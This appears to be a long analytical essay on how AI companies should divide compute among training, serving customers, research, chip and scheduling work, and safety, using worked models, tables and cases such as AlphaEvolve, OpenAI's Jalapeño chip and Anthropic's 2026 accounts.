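| Expected tasks | Best training budget | Inference per million tasks | Total inference | Total compute |
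|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 million | 20 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 million | 100 | 1 | 100 | 200 |

A model that will do four times as many tasks justifies twice as much training. The count should include tasks from the company's own research agents as well as its customers, but only those the model will do before a newer one replaces it. If the replacement will arrive in four months instead of eight, halving the number of tasks, the best training budget is about 29% smaller.

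When chips are plentiful, a wrong forecast of demand wastes fairly little compute. A company that trains a model for 1 million tasks and gets 4 million uses 50 units of compute instead of 40, or 25% too much. Training for 4 million and getting 1 million also wastes 25%. The excess rises to about 59% when demand grows eight times as much as planned, as Anthropic's did in 2026. During a shortage, training too little is the worse mistake. The undertrained model needs 40 units of inference for the 4 million tasks, and if the company has only the 20 that a better-trained model would have needed, it must turn away half the tasks.

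A company can trade training compute for inference compute only within limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on a test of difficult science questions. To reach the same score, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million compared with 111,300). The difference in inference compute may be less than 14-fold, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Beyond some point, more inference no longer makes up for less training. A company may also run out of ways to reduce the compute each answer needs through training, and inference will then take most of its compute whatever it does.

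Epoch AI concludes that spending on training and inference should stay within a factor of ten of each other. It considers this last limit the most plausible reason the conclusion could be wrong, and leaves open whether companies will reach it. In 2024, OpenAI's spending was within that range, at about $500 million on final runs and $1.8 billion on inference. The $5 billion it spent on all research compute doesn't belong in this comparison, because most of it went on finding out what to train, and those findings can also improve later models. The rule of equal spending on training and inference is therefore not a reason to give half of a company's compute to research.

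## Estimating what work on chips returns

A company can also use AI labour to write code that makes better use of existing chips, improve how a data centre assigns jobs to machines, help design new chips, or help factories make them. Improvements to existing machines can take effect within weeks, and most of the benefit goes to whoever runs those machines. New chips take years, and suppliers keep part of the gain.

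| Work | Usual wait | Machines that gain | Who keeps the gain at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for existing chips | Days or weeks | Every chip that runs the code | The company using the chips |
| Data-centre scheduling | Weeks or months | Every machine under the scheduler | The data centre's operator |
| Chip design | One to three years or more | New chips of that design | The designer, less what suppliers charge |
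| Chip manufacturing | Probably several years | New chips from factories that adopt the change | The manufacturer, less what customers bargain away |

The waits are rough, and the one for manufacturing is little more than a guess.

### Code and scheduling at Google

AlphaEvolve is the best-documented case, because Google has used it on code, scheduling and chip design. An engineer gives the system instructions, a working program and a second program, called the evaluator, to score it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how language models then propose changes to the code, and the evaluator runs and scores each new version. The best correct versions go into a database that supplies the starting points for the next round. The system keeps the database varied so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

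This works only where a computer can do the scoring. It works well for kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip. *Kernel-Smith* (2026), which applies a similar search to kernels, notes that a computer can check both whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs.

One of Google's targets was a kernel that multiplies large grids of numbers during the training of Gemini, its main family of models. The kernel splits each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the grids and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve looked for a rule to pick the size. Google timed candidate rules on its own AI chips, called TPUs, using grid shapes from real work. It used half the shapes in the search and kept the rest to test whether the rule worked on shapes it wasn't developed on. The rule changes only how the kernel divides the work,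 so it couldn't make the multiplication wrong.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall saving is much smaller because the kernel accounted for only part of the training time (Amdahl's law). A kernel 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its own running time, so a 1% overall saving means it had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. The search took days, compared with several months for engineers.

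AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, a central step in language models, by 32% on a model that was already serving users. A mistake in the kernel could have changed the model's answers, so Google compared each version with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. A company should include such checks in the cost of the project, because random tests can miss rare errors.

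The scheduling problem was stranded capacity. If jobs use all of a machine's memory but only six of its ten processors, the other four sit idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that ranks the available machines for each new job. Google tested the formula in a simulator built from past workloads, then on recent data kept out of the search, and finally in its data centres. The 0.7% of worldwide compute that Google says it recovered was therefore measured in actual use, which makes it better evidence than a benchmark score. But the formula balances ordinary processors against memory, so an AI developer whose bill is mostly for AI chips can't assume it would save 0.7%.

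Other companies have reported larger gains. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, states that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code presumably had more room for improvement than Gemini's. Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, so an AI company can't count on keeping such gains to itself for long.

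### Designing and making new chips

Google also asked AlphaEvolve to reduce the area and power of a TPU circuit that engineers had already optimised. It found some unnecessary bits to remove, and TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. However, design software that Google runs later independently caught the same waste, so the saving would have reached the chip anyway. Google DeepMind says that by May 2026 AlphaEvolve was a regular tool in TPU design, and that one circuit it proposed had gone into the next generation of chips. Google DeepMind gives no figure for the area or power saved.

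An earlier Google system, AlphaChip, arranges components on a chip's surface. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* claims "superhuman" layouts in three generations of TPU. Academic tests found that older layout software did as well or better, but Google replied that the testers had left out the pre-training its method depends on. Three generations of use show that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that they were better than another method's would have been. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same chip with the same amount of computing, with Google's method trained as Google recommends.

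OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is an example of AI helping with a whole design. OpenAI (2026) says the chip went from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months, partly because OpenAI's models helped. Two to three years is more usual, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*.

The project was 15 to 27 months faster than usual, but AI probably accounts for only part of that. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* gives much of the credit to Broadcom, OpenAI's partner, which had spent a decade on chip packaging and had worked on similar chips for years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the models achieved "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimised. But human engineers would typically have found the same improvements weeks or months later, according to Maginative's *OpenAI and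 Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*.

After tape-out, the factory still has to make the chip and engineers have to test it. OpenAI had samples running in June 2026 and planned the first deployment for the end of the year, so the whole process would take at least 15 months, or closer to three years at the usual design speed. HotHardware reports that the next version is due in 2028, so an improvement that just missed Jalapeño's tape-out may have to wait about two years longer.

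More ideas wouldn't shorten these waits much. General-purpose language models can already generate and rank more than 250 ideas for chip architecture in a day, but engineers still have to find out which ones work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* considers the rate at which researchers can run experiments the most likely limit on automated research, including research on chips.

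AI companies have even less control over manufacturing. The chip-making company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of lithography (the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon) several-fold, and it can now simulate much larger areas of a chip. But Substrate still has to turn the results into a process that works in a factory before it can use them to make chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that sceptics of very fast AI progress expect this kind of physical work to hold it back.

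### What a delay of two or three years costs

Better code can reach every installed chip at once, whereas a new design reaches only the chips that a company buys after the design is ready. This difference matters less the faster the company adds chips. If its stock of compute triples in a year, two-thirds of it is new at the end of the year. The table assumes that the company buys only the new design and retires nothing.

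| Years after the first delivery | Share of compute on the new design if the stock triples each year | Share if the stock grows by 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 89% | 36% |
| 3 | 96% | 49% |

Tripling compute each year is close to the recent pace. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. For a company growing that fast, the lack of improvement in old chips reduces the return on chip work only slightly. The wait for the first delivery reduces it much more.

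At an effective discount rate of 30% a year, a gain that comes in two years is worth 59% as much as the same gain today, and one that comes in three years is worth 46% as much.

Suppose a company uses $10 billion of compute a year. It can improve its code, which raises the output of every chip by 1% immediately, or design a chip that does 10% more work for the same cost. Suppliers keep half of the chip's gain, and the new design spreads as in the middle column above. These are the running totals of each project's gains, in present value at a 30% discount rate, before subtracting its cost.

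| End of year | Better code | New chip after two years | New chip after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $177m | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $236m | $197m | $0 |
| 4 | $282m | $400m | $152m |
| 5 | $317m | $568m | $307m |
| 6 | $344m | $701m | $437m |

The improvement in the chip is ten times as large as the improvement in the code. With a two-year wait for the chip, its total return overtakes the code's in the fourth year. A three-year wait delays this until the sixth year and cuts the chip's six-year total by 38%, to only about 1.3 times the code's.

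The example assumes that both gains last for six years, but the company may have to rewrite the code sooner if it changes chips, and a newer chip may replace the design. The example also assumes that the value of the company's compute stays constant. If that value were growing, the chip would look better, because more of its benefit comes in later years.

### What suppliers keep

A company that rents chips by the hour benefits from improving its own code, because it gets more work out of each hour it pays for. But when Google recovers stranded capacity in its data centres through better scheduling, Google has more capacity to use or sell, and a tenant such as Anthropic gains only if the rent falls.

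A company that designs its own chip has to share the gain with more companies, since each supplier has to make a profit. OpenAI did the core design of Jalapeño, and Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity, among other things. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, reportedly makes the chip, and Celestica builds the racks. Broadcom expected billions of dollars in AI revenue, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Build its Own AI Chip with Broadcom*.

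Who gains from an improvement depends on the terms of the contract. Suppose AI makes a chip 10% smaller, so that each silicon wafer yields about 11% more chips. If the AI company pays by the wafer, it gets the extra chips at no extra cost. If it pays a fixed price for each finished chip, the supplier keeps the saving until the two sides negotiate a new price, and a supplier with more orders than it can fill has little reason to lower its prices.

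AI companies spend enough on chips to make designing their own attractive. According to Maginative, a one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $50 billion, including about $35 billion for chips at Nvidia's prices. OpenAI and Broadcom plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of their own chips. Chips for that much capacity would cost about $350 billion at Nvidia's prices, so each 1% that OpenAI saved would be worth $3.5 billion over the life of the programme. Hock Tan, who runs Broadcom, has said that early samples of Jalapeño, a chip Broadcom supplies for the project, cut the cost of inference by about half compared with a typical AI chip. But Broadcom has a commercial interest in that claim, and nobody outside the project has published a test of the chip. OpenAI also still relies heavily on Nvidia for training.

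A company's own chip can save money even if it's no better than Nvidia's. A usable alternative strengthens the company's position in negotiations with Nvidia and reduces the harm from a shortage at any one supplier. AI labour adds to this benefit only if it gets the chip finished sooner or makes it good enough to be a real alternative.

### The tenfold estimate for hardware research

Davidson and his co-authors also modelled an economy in which AI automates some of the work in research and in the production of goods. In their working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. They conclude in their column that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. That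 comparison doesn't match the results table in the working paper, so the figure is best treated as a rough indication that returns to hardware research are high. It doesn't show that hardware research is ten times as valuable as software research.

The estimate is high because hardware research has historically had much weaker diminishing returns than other fields. This is compatible with ideas becoming harder to find, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan et al., 2026) reports for computer hardware. The industry needed more and more researchers, but each increase in effort brought large improvements. Suppose chips became 32 times as good, which is five doublings, each time research effort doubled. In a field where the same increase in effort brought only half a doubling, the return would be a tenth as large.

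A company can't apply the tenfold figure to its own budget, because Davidson and colleagues measured an effect on the growth of the whole economy. That effect includes gains to chip designers, manufacturers, their customers and everyone who later uses the chips, and an AI company gets only some of these gains. Much of the past progress in hardware also came from factories and the companies that equip them. OpenAI can automate its own design work, but it doesn't decide how TSMC improves its factories.

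Even if the figure did mean ten times the economic value, much of the advantage could disappear. With a 30% annual discount rate, a company that received 30% of the value after three years would get about 1.4 times as much as from an alternative that paid immediately and in full. The model behind the estimate also assumes that slow human tasks don't hold back the rest of the work, though Davidson and colleagues themselves think such bottlenecks are important. In chip development, these would include testing samples and waiting for the factory.

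A company can get a more useful estimate from its own purchasing plans. Suppose designing a chip costs $500 million and the company would keep savings equal to 5% of its chip spending. To recover the cost, it would have to buy $10 billion of chips if there were no delay, or about $22 billion with a three-year wait and a 30% discount rate. OpenAI plans to buy far more than that, but a smaller developer would probably do better to use its AI labour on code for the chips it already has.

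## Choosing the split over time

A company can't choose the research share, s, just from estimates of what each use earns, because research earns money later than serving does and the company can change the share over time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* separates finding the cheapest mix of compute and people for a given amount of research from deciding how much research, training and serving to do in each period. A company should get the mix right before it judges the amount, because if it wastes half its experiments, research will look like a poor investment when the problem is how the company runs it.

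### The rule for one moment

The rule of equal returns applies between research and other work as well as within research, but the income from research comes later and has to be discounted. The company should move compute to research until one more unit there would add only as much discounted future income as it would earn now in other work.

Suppose the company with 1,000 units of compute uses 700 to serve customers at $10 a unit, and one more unit of research for a year would raise efficiency by 0.05%. That would add $3.50 a year to the income from the 700 units. If the improvement is permanent and the effective discount rate is 30%, it is worth $3.50 / 0.30, or about $11.70, so the company gains by using the unit for research instead of selling it for $10. The next unit of research will probably add a little less. When a unit adds only 0.043%, it is worth about $10, and the company should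 stop moving units to research.

A calculation like this can undervalue research if it counts only present benefits. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) works out the same rule for a developer dividing a fixed budget between training a single model and letting it make more attempts at each task. The developer should train until a little more training helps only as much as using the same budget for more attempts. But while training is still making each extra attempt more useful, it is worth more than this comparison suggests. Similarly, a company undervalues an improvement to its AI if it counts only the work done on today's chips, because the improved AI will also help with later research and run on next year's larger stock of chips.

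A company therefore has to plan over several years. The planner in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, does this when it divides compute between training and running AI. Two invented cases show how different the best plans can be. Both use continuous compounding, so growth of 100% a year multiplies efficiency by about 2.72 each year.

### A plan with a fixed end date

Suppose a company knows that its business will end in five years. Its efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the share of compute that goes to research, up to 100% a year if all of it does. There is no discounting, and customers buy whatever the company produces at a constant price. With no research, the company produces one unit of work a year, or five in total.

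If it does nothing but research for t years and then nothing but other work, its total is

(5 − t) × e^t

| Years of research | Years of other work | Efficiency at the switch | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 7.4 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 20.1 | 40.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 90.0 | 45.0 |

The best plan is four years of research and one year of harvest, which produces almost 11 times as much as doing no research.

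If research has no diminishing returns, the company should switch all its compute from research to other work on the same day. Suppose one unit of compute does research for a day, and this raises efficiency enough to regain the day's lost output in every remaining year. The research is then worthwhile if more than a year is left. This holds for every unit, so they should all switch together. If research raises efficiency by g a year, the switch should come 1/g years before the end. At 50% growth, the company would stop research two years before the end. At 20%, it would stop five years before the end, so it would never start if it had five years or less.

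If the company had to keep the same share throughout the five years, it would do best with 74% research, for a total of 13.9. It would get about four times as much by doing all the research first, because a gain in efficiency helps only with the other work done after it.

But the plan is fragile. If the business ends after four years instead of five, the company will have spent all its time on research and sold nothing.

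### A plan with no end date

Now suppose that the business goes on for ever, and that research has diminishing returns. Efficiency grows each year at a rate of

0.5 × √s

All the compute would give growth of 50% a year, and a quarter of it would give 25%. The first quarter of the compute therefore adds as much growth as the other three-quarters.

If the company keeps s constant, its income starts at 1 − s and grows at 0.5√s a year. With an effective discount rate of r, all its future income is worth

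(1 − s) / (r − 0.5√s)

This is the usual formula for the value of a growing income, and it works only if r is higher than the growth rate.

The best share follows from the equal-return rule. Moving a small amount of compute to other work adds 1 for each unit moved. Moving it to research raises the growth rate by 0.25/√s for each unit, which is the slope of 0.5√s. The extra efficiency raises all future income in proportion, so its value is the slope times the formula above. The two returns are equal when

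(0.25/√s) × (1 − s) / (r − 0.5√s) = 1

Writing x for √s and multiplying out gives

0.25x² − rx + 0.25 = 0

This equation has two solutions, but the larger one would require more compute than the company has. The smaller one is

√s = (r − √(r² − 0.25)) / 0.5

The same share remains best every year, because higher efficiency raises the returns on research and on other work equally. The last column below shows how much of its value the company would lose if it used 40% of its AI labour for research whatever the discount rate.

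| Effective discount rate (r) | Best research share | Value lost by choosing 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 57% | 2.4% |
| 55% | 41% | less than 0.1% |
| 60% | 29% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 18% | 7.0% |
| 100% | 7% | 18.1% |

Lowering the discount rate from 60% to 52% roughly doubles the best share. Few companies know their effective discount rate to within eight points, since it includes guesses about risk and about how long an advantage will last. At 50% or below, the formula gives no usable answer, because the company could grow at least as fast as it discounts the future, and putting off sales would always look attractive. No real company can do that for ever, so the assumptions don't hold in that range.

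The best share is just as sensitive to how productive research is. At a discount rate of 60%, raising the 0.5 in the growth formula to 0.55 raises the best share from 29% to 43%, and lowering it to 0.45 reduces the share to 20%. Estimates of what AI adds to research vary by far more than 10%, even within one company. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. A month later, the company's research staff said that AI made them four times as productive. The two figures measure different things, but a manager choosing a number for the formula could use one or the other to defend almost any research share.

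So a company would need to know both the discount rate and the return on research very precisely to tell that the right share is 57% and not 40%. It needs less precision to choose a reasonable share. In the table, a company that chose 40% would lose less than 3% of its value at any discount rate between 52% and 60%. It would lose a lot more only if the true discount rate were very high, as it might be if rivals could quickly copy each improvement.

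### From the first plan towards the second

Real companies don't keep exactly the same share of AI labour on improving AI for ever, but they come much closer to that than to stopping serving customers for years. This is partly because diminishing returns make the switch from improving AI to serving customers gradual, and partly because companies have no known end date. Diminishing returns alone don't produce a steady share. If growth is 0.5√s, where s is the share spent improving AI, and the business still ends after five years, the best share is 100% until just over three years before the end. It then falls to 87% with three years left, 30% with two and 7% with one.

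If the model has no end date and no diminishing returns to research, it gives an absurd result. The company never sells anything as long as efficiency grows faster than the company discounts the future, because another year of research is always worth more than selling now.

Nobody knows when an AI company's advantage will end. If the chance of its ending is the same every year, the company should plan as if the business will last forever and add that chance to its discount rate. Suppose a company discounts by 32% a year for waiting and ordinary risk, and estimates a 20% chance each year of losing its market. Its effective rate is then 52%, at which the second model gives a research share of 57%. If the company raises its estimate to 28%, the share falls to 29%. For most AI companies, rivals are the main source of this risk.

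A company also needs income to pay its bills while the research is going on. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $5.50, after partner fees and marketing, for each dollar it spent on compute to serve paying customers. At that rate, a company could put up to 82% of its compute bill into research and still cover the whole bill from sales. Staff and other costs lower this limit, while money from investors can raise it for a time. If serving becomes less profitable, the limit falls, to 50% at $2 of income per dollar of serving compute.

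A company can also serve customers at a profit now to pay for more research later. Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of compute at $10–15 million per megawatt and says that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. A company with margins like these can put the profit into training.

Uncertain demand makes the need for income harder to plan for. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's cloud commitments are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. If many of them left, Anthropic would need income more, but its serving chips would earn less. Moving chips from research to serving would earn nothing without customers waiting to use them. The company would do better to rent out the spare chips or use them for research, and to save money elsewhere.

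A company that followed the five-year plan would also do research for four years without finding out which improvements customers wanted. That is a strong reason to keep serving some customers, but it gives a company that already has millions of users little reason to move another tenth of its compute from research to serving.

### Amodei's argument for a middle share

In *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Anthropic's chief executive on why a company that expects rapid AI progress wouldn't put nearly everything into research. Amodei had described a simplified company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on inference. The inference supports $150 billion of revenue, leaving a profit of $50 billion. Patel objected that Amodei was treating the 50% share for training as given. He argued that if more research brings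 faster progress, the company should spend more than half on it and give up the profit.

Amodei replied that the returns to training are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of compute adds about the same capability. Raising the training share from 50% to 70% makes the training run only 1.4 times as large, so the extra $20 billion is worth much less per dollar than the first $50 billion. The company might do better to spend it on serving or on good engineers. He concluded that a company should spend a fraction "of order one" on research, by which he meant neither 5% nor 95%. He added that a company needs income from serving customers to buy next year's compute, and needs to train new models to keep those customers.

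His view fits the numbers if the extra compute only makes the next model bigger. Moving $20 billion out of serving would cut his company's revenue from $150 billion to $90 billion. To make up the loss, the company would have to earn $5 instead of $3 for each dollar it spent on serving the better model. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, multiplying training compute by 1.4 is associated with a rise of about 2.2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Customers would have to pay two-thirds more per unit of compute for that improvement, which seems unlikely.

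But most research compute goes on experiments and other work, not on making the next model bigger. A training run loses most of its value when the next model replaces it, while a better training method can stay useful for years. The discount rate then matters more than the logarithm. In the open-ended model, at a discount rate of 60%, a company that uses 70% for research is worth 19% less than one that uses 50%. At a rate of 52%, it is worth only 2% less.

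Logarithmic returns don't determine a particular share either. Suppose that a research share of s is worth B × ln(s) to a company, and that the rest of its compute is worth V × (1 − s). One more unit of research is then worth B/s and one more unit of other work is worth V, so the best share is B/V, which could be 10% or 90%. The company shouldn't cut research to almost nothing, because the first units are extremely valuable, and it shouldn't stop serving customers, because it needs income. But to choose between 30% and 70%, it still has to estimate B and V. Amodei seems to accept this, since he called the 50% a stylised figure and said it wasn't exactly Anthropic's target.

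Diminishing returns can be a reason to train less than companies do now. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a company that chooses how large a language model to train and how much data to train it on, then sells the model's output, at a higher price if the model is better. If the highest price that customers will pay rises with the logarithm of the model's quality, Hao and Merrill find that companies currently spend more on training than would maximise profit. Current spending makes sense only if doubling the quality raises that price by around 70%, which means that customers' willingness to pay for more quality barely diminishes. If training data runs short or chips stop improving, current trends in spending aren't justified at all under their model.

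Hao and Merrill assume a company without rivals and leave out experiments, so their result is no reason for any particular company to cut its research. But it does show that Amodei's argument omits how much customers will pay for a better model. A company can have steeply diminishing returns in capability and still profit from more training if a small lead wins most of the market.

Amodei also said that a company has a target for the split, but demand determines the actual split. When demand is higher than expected, serving takes more of the compute and research gets less. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 don't fit this well. Demand was far above its plan, yet serving paying customers took at most 27% of the compute bill in the first half of the year, compared with 40% in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Anthropic still made its first operating profit in the second quarter, according to Understanding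 AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Amodei's simplified company earns $3 for each dollar it spends on serving. Anthropic earned much more than that, so it could afford a larger research share than he had assumed. It evidently either chose to keep its research chips on research despite the extra demand, or couldn't move them to serving.

### Reviewing the split

Since the best share is so uncertain, a company will probably learn more by changing its split slightly and measuring the result than by refining a formula. Small changes are also cheap to reverse. Anthropic already moves some work around, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), which cites a source who says that the company schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. A company can do the same thing on purpose and over longer periods, with a procedure like this one:

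1. Before any change, write down the current research share, the estimated return on one more unit in each use, and the effective discount rate. This makes it harder to adjust the discount rate afterwards to suit the result.
2. Move about 2% of the compute from serving to research for a quarter. Give it to research teams chosen at random and leave similar teams as they were.
3. Count the sales lost and the customers who left, then compare the two groups of teams by the improvements that still hold up when someone else tests them.
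4. Repeat the trial in the other direction, because the loss from giving up research compute may differ from the gain from adding it.
5. Change the normal share only if two trials in a row point the same way, and then by a few percentage points at most.

For the company with 1,000 units, a trial with 20 units for a quarter costs $50 in lost sales. If the teams with extra compute raise efficiency by 0.3% more than the others, the gain on 700 units at $10 each is $21 a year. At a discount rate of 30%, that is worth about $38 if the improvement stays useful for three years and $51 if it lasts for five. Whether the trial is worth its cost therefore depends on how long improvements last, so the company should check how long its earlier ones stayed in use. It also needs to know how much similar teams' results usually differ. If the normal difference is 0.5%, a gain of 0.3% may be luck, and the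 company should repeat the trial before moving more compute.

The quarterly trial will miss some of the return, because a new training method may take more than three months to reach customers. Managers can record promising results and review them a year later. It would also help to record what share of the company's technical advances comes from AI, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish.

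Between trials, managers can watch for signs that the share of AI labour used to improve AI is badly wrong. Each sign can have another cause, which they should rule out first.

| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leave for a better model although capacity was available | Too little research | Poorly chosen research, or slow releases |
| Good ideas wait weeks for experiment compute | Too little research | A shortage of one type of chip |
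| The company turns away many customers at full price | Too much research | A short peak, or customers who asked several suppliers |
| Tested improvements per research chip-hour keep falling | Too much research | A long project that hasn't finished |
| Research scores rise but customers' results don't | Too much research of that kind | A delay before release |

A company should act quickly on some of these signs. Axios reports that when Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. A company that sees customers moving to a rival because of usage limits can shift some chips to serving within days and shift them back later. It should wait for the next trial before acting on slower signs, such as a fall in tested improvements.

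Agreeing on triggers for changing the split in advance helps, because nobody is defending a particular project at that point. A company might decide to cut research by five percentage points if its cash falls below a year of committed payments and customers are waiting, or to pause an increase if the new teams' results don't hold up. It could also plan a full review if one more point on the Epoch index begins to raise its research productivity by 15%, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Any acceleration might not last, so reaching that threshold should lead to new measurements and perhaps a temporary increase in research, with a date set for checking whether the acceleration has continued.

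One quarter's revenue is a poor basis for changing the split. Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and commentators interpreted this differently. Understanding AI raised the possibility that demand for its products was close to saturation, which would make extra serving compute less valuable. thezvi attributed much of the slowdown to Anthropic's models becoming less attractive relative to OpenAI's, which might call for more research, or for better research with the same compute. Yet Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity that quarter, so it evidently still expected more demand than its own chips could meet. Its managers could test these explanations by checking whether customers who cut their spending had hit usage limits, moved to another model or finished their work, and whether they came back after Opus 5.5 appeared in September.

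## Adjusting for rivals and for safety

The plans in the previous section included rivals only as a risk that raises the effective discount rate. But rivals can also be a reason to do more research, because a company may lose customers if its model falls behind. The first effect lowers the best research share and the second raises it, so a company has to estimate both.

### Copying and racing

Rivals can copy an improvement by reading published research, hiring people who worked on it, or training their own models on the improved model's answers. Once several companies sell the same quality, the price falls. Suppose copying lowers the price of a given amount of AI work by 20% a year. In the square-root example, this raises the effective discount rate from 60% to 80%, and the best research share falls from 29% to 12%.

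Racing changes the other number in that example, the yearly growth in income if all the compute went to research. This was 50%, on the assumption that better AI only lets the same chips do more work. The figure is higher if a better model also wins customers from rivals or keeps customers who would have left. With r for the effective discount rate and k for this growth rate, the formula for the best share becomes

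√s = r/k − √((r/k)² − 1)

Only the ratio of r to k matters.

| Situation | r | k | Best research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 60% | 50% | 29% |
| Copying alone | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Copying and weak racing | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Copying and equal racing | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| Copying and strong racing | 80% | 75% | 48% |

Copying raises r by a third here, so racing has to raise k by a third to bring the share back to 29%. If racing raises k by more than that, the company should do more research than it would without rivals.

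Copying is likely to be the stronger effect when customers choose mainly on price and rivals can learn the improvement by using the product. Racing is likely to be stronger when customers want the best model and then stay with it, for example because they have built software around it. A shortage of chips weakens racing, because a company that already turns customers away can't serve new ones. It may still be able to charge more for a better model.

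The balance also depends on the type of research. Rivals can study a model's answers, but they can't see the code that runs it inside a data centre. A company whose rivals copy quickly might therefore do better to move some research from improving model quality to lowering serving costs than to cut research altogether.

### How fast rivals catch up

Copying by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is the easiest kind to measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. At an effective discount rate of 60%, extra income that lasts for four months is worth 18% as much as the same income for ever, and extra income that lasts for a year is worth 45% as much.

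A company can keep earning income from a model after the four-month lag. Someone who downloads a free model still needs chips to run it, and Epoch AI also found in May that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Anthropic's high income per dollar of serving compute would also be hard to explain if copying had already removed its advantage. Income from a model could fall sooner once chips are plentiful.

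The leader will usually have released something better by the time the open models catch up, but it keeps its lead only while it continues to do research. When the open models catch up quickly, each improvement is less valuable, but stopping research is also more dangerous.

Anthropic's prospectus emphasises competition. It says that new models drive usage and revenue and that the company needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express. thezvi reads the filing as a plan for "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the filing is weak evidence of how many customers would leave if Anthropic fell behind. But Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with that emphasis on competition.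 Most of its compute spending goes to research and internal use, and an independent analysis found that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

For companies at the frontier, racing therefore seems to be the stronger effect at present. But a company well behind them can get much of their capability by waiting a few months, and use more of its own compute to serve customers, unless it has a realistic chance of taking the lead.

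### Safety's share of the compute

Anthropic's prospectus says that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, and that its returns are unclear. The Indian Express adds that the filing doesn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research.

A company can estimate at least the commercial part of the return on safety work. Suppose a safety problem would delay a new model by six months at the company with 700 serving units, each earning $10 a year. If the model would have made those units 20% more productive, the delay costs $700. Ten units of safety work that reduce the chance of the delay from 30% to 10% save $140 on average, compared with the $100 a year they could have earned from customers. This estimate leaves out any harm to people outside the company, so a company that uses only this calculation will do less safety work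 than those people would want.

Anthropic reported that about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety in the week of 13–20 July 2026, and gave a figure of about 12% for research that AI drives. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the safety work as alignment (making models do what their developers intend), interpretability (studying how models work internally) and evaluation.

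Press accounts disagree about what the 12% measures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes it as the share of compute for AI-driven research that went to safety, and most other outlets agree. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research. The first reading fits better with Anthropic's explanation of its method. Soni, reporting for Reuters, writes that Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. That rule would lower safety's share but would not change the share of research that AI drives.

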